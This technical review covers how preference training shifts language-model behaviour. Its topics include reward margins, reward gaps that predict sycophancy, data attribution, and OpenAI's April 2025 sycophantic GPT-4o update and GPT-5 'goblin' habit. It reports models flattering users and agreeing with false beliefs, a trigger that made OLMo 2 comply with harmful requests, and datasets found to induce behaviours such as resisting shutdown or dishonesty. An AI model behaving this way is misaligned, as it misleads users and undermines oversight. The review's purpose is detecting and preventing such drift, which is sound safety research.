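The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit model on the reworded answers, but its accuracy had fallen only about four points from its original level, while the explicit model's had fallen nearly nine. Razin, Lin and colleagues argue that the original test answers already count as new wordings of familiar content, which would explain why the implicit reward trailed there too. Their maths results are clearer. After training on one set of maths problems, both rewards were about 97% accurate on held-out problems from that set. On a different maths benchmark, the explicit model was 99% accurate and the implicit reward 52%, little better than guessing.

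The two papers report opposite results on unfamiliar subjects. Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward behind when they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles, whereas Razin, Lin and colleagues found it ahead by ten points when they moved from general chat to maths and code. Unfamiliar text can therefore distort a margin by an amount nobody can yet predict, which is another reason to report each test set separately.

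Other researchers had suggested that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find: a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The valid route scored higher under the implicit reward in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than under the explicit reward model. Yet the same model could not write any valid routes, an extreme case of the gap between ranking and writing described earlier.

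To monitor for drift, evaluators can write each test answer in several ways, with as few shared words as possible, and compare the margins. A real change in sycophancy should appear in most versions, whereas a change in only one is more likely to come from the wording.

### Pairs with no better answer

Margins can also be large when neither response is better. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a seven-billion-parameter model translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, and scored the translations with an automatic quality metric. They used the best and worst translations of a sentence as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They then trained the model with DPO on clear pairs only, and computed margins on new pairs of both kinds.

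If raters are evenly split between two answers, the ideal margin is β log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The average margin on tied pairs was indeed close to zero, but individual margins varied enormously:

| Training data | β | Clear pairs: average margin (standard deviation) | Tied pairs: average margin (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 0.1 | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Clear pairs only | 0.5 | 9.5 (13.2) | 0.6 (9.4) |
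| Clear pairs only | 1.0 | 10.0 (11.1) | 0.4 (7.9) |
| Clear and tied pairs | 0.5 | 2.3 (3.2) | 0.3 (3.2) |

The paper puts the spread of margins on tied pairs at about 9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 9 means 99.99% certainty that one answer is better. The tuned models' margins implied that kind of certainty on most tied pairs, in one direction or the other. The metric may have missed real differences in some of these pairs, but hardly enough to justify such certainty. DPO rewards a model for widening the margin on every training pair, and training only on clear pairs provides no examples where the margin should stay small.

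Including tied pairs in training cut the spread to about a third, but the translations got worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this loss with modified versions of DPO that allow for ties, which also reduced the standard deviation on tied pairs to between 1.3 and 2.4.

A large margin on a single pair is therefore poor evidence of a preference. Averaging helps, but slowly. With a standard deviation of 9.4, the average over 100 pairs still has a standard error of 0.94. Comparing two versions on the same pairs should remove some of this variation, though none of these experiments measured how much. A set of tied pairs would provide an estimate, because the responses in each pair are equally good and any change in margin between versions can't reflect a difference in quality. The developer should look at the spread of those changes, since their average can stay near zero even when individual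 margins change a lot in both directions.

### Causes and controls

The table lists ways a margin or an implicit reward can mislead. Other sections cover two of these, likelihood displacement and ordinary sampling variation.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Small uniform change in token probabilities | Margin changes in proportion to the length difference within each pair, and reverses when the rejected answer is longer | Margins averaged per token; test sets in which each side is longer equally often |
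| Longer answers from a new version | Average implicit reward of the model's own answers rises along with their token count | Token counts; comparison of answers of similar length |
| Overcorrection for length | Little overall correlation with length, but shorter answers win within prompts | Correlation between reward and length within each prompt |
| Bias substitution after a correction | The targeted flaw shrinks on fixed data while another habit changes in new answers | Fresh answers with and without the correction, measured for quality, length, confidence and sycophancy |
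| Wording | Margin moves for one phrasing and stays still or reverses for another | Paraphrased and translated copies of each pair |
| Unfamiliar text | Accuracy or margin jumps when pairs from a new source enter the set | Separate results for each source; an explicit reward model for comparison |
| No real difference between the answers | Large margins in both directions with an average near zero | Tied pairs, with the full spread plotted |
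| Likelihood displacement | Margin grows while the preferred answer becomes less likely | Separate log-probabilities for the two answers |
| Sampling variation | Scores of freshly written answers differ although the model is the same | A null test |

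## Predicting drift from reward gaps in the preference data

All the measurements so far require a tuned model. But the preference pairs, and often a reward model, exist before tuning starts, so a developer could check them for early signs of drift. The natural quantity to check is the feature reward gap, which is the average reward of answers that show a feature, such as agreement with the user, minus the average reward of answers that don't. If agreeing answers have a higher average reward, training should increase agreement, and a little algebra gives an estimate of how much.

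### From a reward gap to a change in frequency

The optimal model, as derived earlier, is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Suppose a share p of the reference model's answers to a prompt show the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the rest. In the optimal model, the share becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

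and subtracting p gives

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

When rewards are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The difference m₁ − m₀ is then about the gap divided by β, and the denominator is about 1, which leaves

$$p' - p \approx p(1-p)\,\frac{\text{gap}}{\beta}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, the reward gap is 0.5 in favour of agreement, and β = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. The rule predicts that the agreement rate will rise by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, to 0.405. If the reward depends only on whether the answer agrees, the exact formula gives 0.414.

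At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the rule predicts a frequency of 1.35, which is impossible. The exact formula gives 0.98. The rule is therefore a guide to the direction of drift, but to its size only under light optimisation. For stronger optimisation, it's better to work in log-odds, where the exact change is log(m₁/m₀). This equals the gap divided by β if the reward depends only on the feature.

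In practice, rewards also vary within each group, which can make even the predicted direction wrong. Suppose all correcting answers have a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing answers have −0.5 and the other 10% have +3. The gap is −0.15, so the rule predicts slightly less agreement. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 52%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few high-scoring answers. A developer with a reward model can guard against this error by computing m₁ and m₀ directly.

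The factor p(1−p) also has to be computed separately for each prompt. If a model always agrees on half of its prompts and never agrees on the other half, its overall rate is 50%, and applying the rule to that rate would predict a rise of 12.5 points for a gap of 0.5 at β = 1. The correct prediction is no change, because p(1−p) is zero on every prompt.

### How raters' choices create the gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. For any behaviour score g, the change in its average on a prompt is

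$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, r)}{\beta}$$

where Z is the average of exp(r/β), the covariance is over the reference model's answers, and the approximation holds for large β. (Their own β is the inverse of the one here.) The covariance is positive when answers that score high on the behaviour also tend to earn high rewards. For a feature that is either present or absent, Cov(g, r) is p(1−p) times the gap, which gives the rule above. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief in the prompt. Light optimisation increases it if the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over such prompts, is positive.

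They then trace the gap to the raters' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that a rater chooses one over the other. If a reward model fits the raters perfectly, its gap is therefore the average log-odds that they choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Pairs of two agreeing answers or two correcting answers don't contribute to the gap.

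How often the agreeing answer wins is not enough to predict the direction of drift. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dreadful. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so light optimisation should reduce agreement slightly. Real reward models fit raters only approximately, but Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still guaranteed to favour agreement if the raters' bias is large enough relative to the model's average error.

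To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions and added a wrong belief, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a false answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward (a positive gap) on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more answers to choose from, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one.

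This is a fairly easy test, because a reward model's bias towards agreement should show up whenever that model is used to select the answer, and it checks only the direction of the change. A PPO-tuned version of the model was more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO, even though most prompts had a negative gap. This is consistent with the theory, since a few prompts with large positive gaps can outweigh many with small negative ones. The share of prompts with a positive gap therefore can't be used alone to predict the overall change.

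The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the first example above, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinarily trained one, among all models that agree no more than the reference model does, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and optimising against a detector tends to exploit its errors. The penalty could also cause reward bias substitution, the shift to a correlated flaw described in the previous section.

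### Agreement in three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to answer directly whether human preference data rewards agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they had an AI grader score answers from three datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. The last column below, which is not in their paper, gives the log-odds that the preferred answer is the more agreeable one, excluding ties. It is a rough stand-in for the reward gap.

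| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Log-odds without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 |

With p = 0.3 and β = 1, a gap of 0.35 predicts that agreement will rise by about seven percentage points. Much of that agreement would be justified, however, because the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23.4 points above its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but 2.3 points below it in Community Alignment. A forecast of sycophancy therefore has to use pairs in which the user is wrong, and a gap measured on one dataset is weak evidence of the gap in another.

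Part of the difference may come from how the raters worked. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. Chatbot Arena's votes come from its own users, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the requests were theirs. Both datasets show larger gaps than Community Alignment, whose annotators were sampled from five countries to study diverse values. That fits the conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these datasets, so they could not check whether the gaps predict drift.

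They did run such a check with AI judges. From 3,602 values seen in real conversations, they searched for 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote one grading rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting a user who has the facts wrong. The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B under each rubric with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

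After 1,000 steps, all 20 models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts. The average rate was 39.9% for these models and 36.9% for their counterparts, compared with 37.9% under a neutral rubric. The difference between the two groups had been only 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.1 points at step 250. The judges' preferences before training correctly predicted the direction of a shift that would have been very hard to see in the models' early behaviour.

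The forecast was based on the judges' scores for answers, and a value's name is a much weaker guide. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. A developer who wants to know whether "empathy" will cause sycophancy has to score agreeing and correcting answers with the actual rubric. The researchers tested only one small model and used a search designed to find values strongly linked to sycophancy, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause sycophancy.

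### Conflict pairs and constraint drift

Properties such as length vary by degree, so a yes-or-no feature is too crude for them. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study datasets where each answer also has a separate score for a property such as length, correctness or safety. They convert the score into a cost, where higher is worse. A pair is a conflict pair if the preferred answer has the higher cost, and a matching pair otherwise. Constraint drift is a rise in the model's expected cost during preference training.

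At the start of DPO, every margin is zero, so the loss pushes equally hard on every pair. Conflict pairs push the model towards costlier answers and matching pairs push it away from them. If a pair's effect on the expected cost is proportional to the cost difference between its two answers, and conflict and matching pairs act equally strongly per unit of cost, then the balance depends only on the data:

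$$\rho^*_{\mathrm{eq}} = \frac{(1-p_c)\times \text{average cost difference in matching pairs}}{p_c \times \text{average cost difference in conflict pairs}}$$

where p_c is the share of conflict pairs. A value of at least 1 predicts that the dataset will correct itself, and a value below 1 predicts drift. With 57% conflict pairs and equal average cost differences, ρ*eq is 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75, so the prediction is drift.

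The prediction depends on whether preferred answers have a higher average cost than rejected ones. ρ*eq also suggests a remedy. If its value is 0.75, giving conflict pairs three quarters of their normal weight in training should balance the two sides.

Liu and Yan tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets. They trained the model with conflict pairs at five average weights, from zero to full, and estimated the weight at which drift changed sign.

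| Dataset | Separate criterion | Conflict pairs | ρ*eq | Weight with zero drift | Drift at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length | 57% | 0.71 | 0.76 | +20 characters |
| GSM8K | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | 0.27 | +5.9 points of error |
| ARC | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | 0.61 | +1.9 points of error |
| Math-Calc | Correctness | 56% | 0.80 | 0.50 | +2.6 points of error |
| TL;DR | Length | 58% | 0.59 | 0.43 | +1 character |
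| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 2.5% | 1 or more | – | −0.003 in safety cost |

The prediction was right for all six datasets, but these were easy cases. Five have a majority of conflict pairs and the sixth has almost none, so predicting drift whenever conflicts outnumber matches would also have been right for all six. The formula would be more useful than counting pairs on a dataset with few but severe conflicts, and none of the six is clearly of that kind.

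The zero-drift weights provide a test of the assumption that conflict and matching pairs act equally strongly. If they did, the weight with zero drift would equal ρ*eq. Dividing ρ*eq by the observed weight gives the relative strength of conflict pairs, which is about 1.5 for GSM8K, 1.2 for ARC, 1.6 for Math-Calc, 1.4 for TL;DR and 0.9 for HelpSteer2. So conflict pairs were the stronger in four of the five datasets, and the formula underestimated their effect. (The comparison is looser for the two length datasets, because Liu and Yan cut the weight most for pairs with the largest differences.)

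Part of the discrepancy arises during training, because the model learns some pairs faster than others. When Liu and Yan recalculated the balance for HelpSteer2 with the actual margins, it fell from 0.71 at the start to 0.60. A dataset with a value of 1.3 would be classed as self-correcting but might still drift, so developers should probably treat values between 1 and about 1.6 as inconclusive.

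A more serious weakness is how the study measures drift. It measures only how the model divides probability between the two answers in each training pair. DPO is designed to shift probability towards the preferred answer, so if preferred answers cost more on average, this measure will nearly always rise when training works. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the text the model writes, which, as an earlier section showed, need not match its rankings.

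The size of the drift is also uncertain. In a separate comparison in the same paper, ordinary DPO drifted by 59 characters on HelpSteer2, not 20. Reducing the weight of conflict pairs and adjusting the margin during training cut that drift to about 19 characters.

### The same data with different outcomes

Forecasts from preference data also assume that the behaviour changes during preference training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 questions about contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

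Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the movement. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, became only one point more neutral but 15 points more supportive. Neither dataset contains preference pairs, so no reward gap could have predicted these shifts.

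Subsequent preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF barely changed these positions. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same positions. This result supports the reward gap rule, which predicts almost no drift when the gap is close to zero.

Their results on synthetic preference data are less encouraging. The preferred and rejected answers deliberately differed in values, and PPO, DPO and SimPO produced different outcomes from the same data. SimPO's difference is unsurprising because it has its own objective. But PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory if they use the same reward and the same β. A reward gap describes that optimum, and real runs stop at different distances from it, so a forecast needs to be checked against at least one real run with the same algorithm.

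### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic answers

A reward gap can only include features that someone can find in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. When the user objected to a correct answer to a factual question, the model gave up that answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

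The preference data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 pairs, or 0.004% of the total, involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the answers in those pairs was sycophantic. An audit that labelled each answer for this kind of sycophancy would therefore have found no cases. The derivation of the reward gap rule can't predict this result either, because it treats every prompt separately. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so training on ordinary requests can change how the model responds to an objection.

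Blank and colleagues found that drift can be predicted from the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B had written every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under Qwen3-32B and its probability under Qwen3-0.6B. Training towards that reward pulls the student model towards the traits that distinguish the larger model from the smaller one, including how readily it gives way to users.

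Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and compared each model's sycophancy with

$$\ln\frac{\text{sycophancy rate of the preferred writer}}{\text{sycophancy rate of the rejected writer}}$$

This log-ratio explained 76% of the variation. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, and the model trained to prefer its answers over the smaller model's reached 35% sycophancy. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as preferred, lowered sycophancy to 0.6%.

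This is the most practical forecast in this section because it needs no labels for individual pairs. A developer can run an existing behavioural test on the writers before training begins, but the forecast has been shown for only one behaviour. Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect the writers' difference in size, which could affect the student in other ways.

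The contrast between the two answers seems to matter more than the preferred answers alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other preference-training methods matched or exceeded DPO's increase.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its pairs

Sometimes the responsible pairs can be identified. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, and found that DPO had made it more likely to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It complied with these requests 7.6% of the time, up from almost never before DPO, though it still refused harmful requests without the added instruction.

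Their method compares internal activations. For a prompt where the model's answer changed, they run both the old and new answers through the model as it was before DPO, then subtract the old answer's average activations from the new answer's. For each preference pair, they subtract the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. If the two vectors point in a similar direction, training on that pair probably encouraged the change.

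The pairs with the highest similarity were largely mislabelled. They contained harmful requests, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model with changes to the 30,000 highest-ranked of its 378,341 pairs:

| Change to the data | Harmful compliance | Same change to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | – |
| Remove 30,000 pairs | 2.9% | 6.7% |
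| Swap the labels of 30,000 pairs | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Retraining makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation, although it covers one behaviour in one model family. Swapping labels also lowered accuracy on GSM8K maths problems from 72.5% to about 68%.

Xiao and Aranguri did not have to name the behaviour in advance. They grouped prompts and preference pairs by similarity and then read the groups, which also revealed that the model had started putting titles in bold and giving longer replies to short greetings. The method needs answers from the trained model, so it can explain drift but not forecast it.

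A cruder audit, using only the data, could have come first. Xiao and Aranguri also had a language model rate the toxicity of both answers in every pair and ranked the pairs by the difference. Removing the top 3,000 pairs cut harmful compliance to 3.5%, compared with 5.1% when the same number were removed using the activation method. A broader check for pairs where the preferred answer was more harmful would have found many of the pairs behind the trigger, even though the developers could not have guessed the trigger itself.

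The activation method worked much less well on sycophancy in OLMo 3. When Blank and colleagues used it to remove up to 60,000 pairs, the sycophancy rate barely changed. They conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. If so, reading or filtering individual pairs won't reveal it.

### Features that nobody thought to name

Every forecast in this section starts with a feature the developer has named. A developer can check hundreds of features, but a surprising side effect is one the developer didn't think to name. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset for teaching business skills that was used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, Anthropic found that the dataset had made the model more dishonest.

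Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 datasets. They also showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to predict a behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same datasets.

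These datasets contain demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs, and the search favoured effects that are hard to foresee, so the scores don't measure how predictable the effects of ordinary training data are. The language model's lead suggests an easy extra step. Before training, a developer could ask a strong model what side effects a dataset might have and add its answers to the list of features to check. Even so, few lists would have included words for creatures, the feature OpenAI had to audit in one of the two ChatGPT cases that follow.

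## Two ChatGPT cases in which reward signals shifted behaviour

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which its reward signals changed ChatGPT's behaviour in unintended ways. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and from late 2025 successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. No outside researcher has checked either account, and neither includes the rewards or training data needed to do so.

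### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. Training includes reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each signal affects the model's behaviour.

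The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift.

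Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores sycophantic answers 0.4 lower than other answers on average, while user feedback scores them 0.6 higher. If the primary signal gets 80% of the weight and user feedback gets 20%, sycophantic answers score 0.2 lower overall, so training should reduce sycophancy. With equal weights they score 0.1 higher, and training should increase it, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the score differences, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for the real update.

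Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings reward agreement when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do with thumbs ratings. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the same point in a quote published by Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research. Public data offers some support. In Chatbot Arena, where voters also write the prompts, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 points when the stakes were high. In HH-RLHF, which has simulated users, that preference shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. The study did not examine ChatGPT's own ratings.

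OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It mentions a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday.

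### The checks before launch

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers in high-stakes situations such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
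| A/B tests with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Favourable |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | How often the model agrees when it shouldn't | Not part of the launch process |

The A/B tests involved real users, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they counted thumbs ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in such a test whether it helps users or flatters them. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH, but flattery could explain that too.

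OpenAI decided that the favourable numbers outweighed the testers' impressions. In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls this the biggest mistake of the episode. In hindsight he is right, but it is hard to know how much weight the impressions deserved beforehand, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

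Accounts also differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

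OpenAI did not directly compare sycophancy in the old and new versions, although its published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks whether a test would have caught the problem. The answer depends on how closely the test resembles real use.

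OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory feature worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Conversations from a different user's history also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. A sycophancy test with no personal context could therefore understate the sycophancy that users with memory switched on will see.

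The choice of comparison version also matters. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and described its answers as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Comparing HH with GG would have measured only the latest change. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would show the accumulated change.

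Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, offer some users early test versions and publish fuller release notes. It also said that it could now block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. That makes false alarms more harmful, since a proxy that changes for an irrelevant reason could hold up a harmless update.

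OpenAI also tried a more realistic check before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The model's safety documentation, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, describes estimating the rates of safety-relevant behaviours on prompts resembling real traffic. Because it measured safety-relevant behaviours, this check probably would not have counted mentions of goblins, which were very noticeable by then.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 series

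In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

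A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many uses, but OpenAI gives no absolute rates. If one answer in a thousand had contained the word before, the new rate would still be under three in a thousand. A general evaluation would not detect such a change. Even a word count would need roughly 10,000 answers from each version to detect the change reliably.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of "goblin". Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes users who saw the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

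The setting's system prompt, which included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", was part of the explanation. But mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

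This is a feature reward gap measured within each task, so differences in topic or difficulty between tasks can't explain it. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but a figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 of 21). If the reward were unrelated to the words and the datasets were independent, the reward would favour the words in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, so the tendency is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI gives no average gap, so the rule linking reward gaps to drift can predict only that mentions would rise, not by how much.

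The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style in which creatures happened to be common. Either would make the words more frequent, so the distinction hardly matters for predicting the increase, but it matters more for fixing it, because a reward that favours the style could produce another tic after the goblins are removed. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in the same outputs and scoring them again would help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

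### How the habit spread and persisted

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from elsewhere in ChatGPT. To see why, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have grown to about 0.06%. The reward gap rule could not have predicted that mentions would also rise without the prompt, because training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to another. The rule missed the sycophancy in OLMo 3 for the same reason.

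OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so the model uses those words more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the words still more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

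OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It launched without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that setting off. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction there that suppressed the habit without changing the model's weights.

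Outside evidence supports the rise in creature words but not OpenAI's explanation of it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a confirmation of the trend from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, based on its own traffic. Arena did not tell the models to avoid the words. The post also describes about an hour of testing GPT models, in which simple one-question chats produced no goblins, so the habit evidently depended on context.

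Researchers can test part of the explanation on open models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned habits generalise, recreated the supervised step of the feedback loop, but not the reward that started it. The researchers had a small model answer 10,000 ordinary prompts under a Nerdy-style prompt that required a goblin in every answer, and kept the answers that complied as fine-tuning data.

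### Why neither case produced an early warning

With GPT-4o, OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but relied on aggregate signals that couldn't distinguish it from helpfulness. User approval was falsely reassuring because many users liked the sycophancy, at least in a short trial. In the case of the creature words, investigators found the cause through a reward gap for one named feature, but only after people had noticed the behaviour and told them what to count.

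OpenAI could have audited the April update in the same way. It would have had to score agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, with the combined reward, because the primary signal alone would probably have looked safe. Labelling sycophancy is harder than searching for a word, but the company already had the behaviour in mind and could have started labelling before training.

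It would have been easy to check whether the reward signal favoured mentions of goblins, but almost impossible to guess that this needed checking. An audit could avoid guessing by calculating a reward gap for every word in the training outputs and inspecting the largest gaps. With 50,000 words, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 2,500 by chance, so the search would need a much stricter threshold and a second sample to confirm its findings. It would also miss sycophancy, which has no fixed vocabulary.

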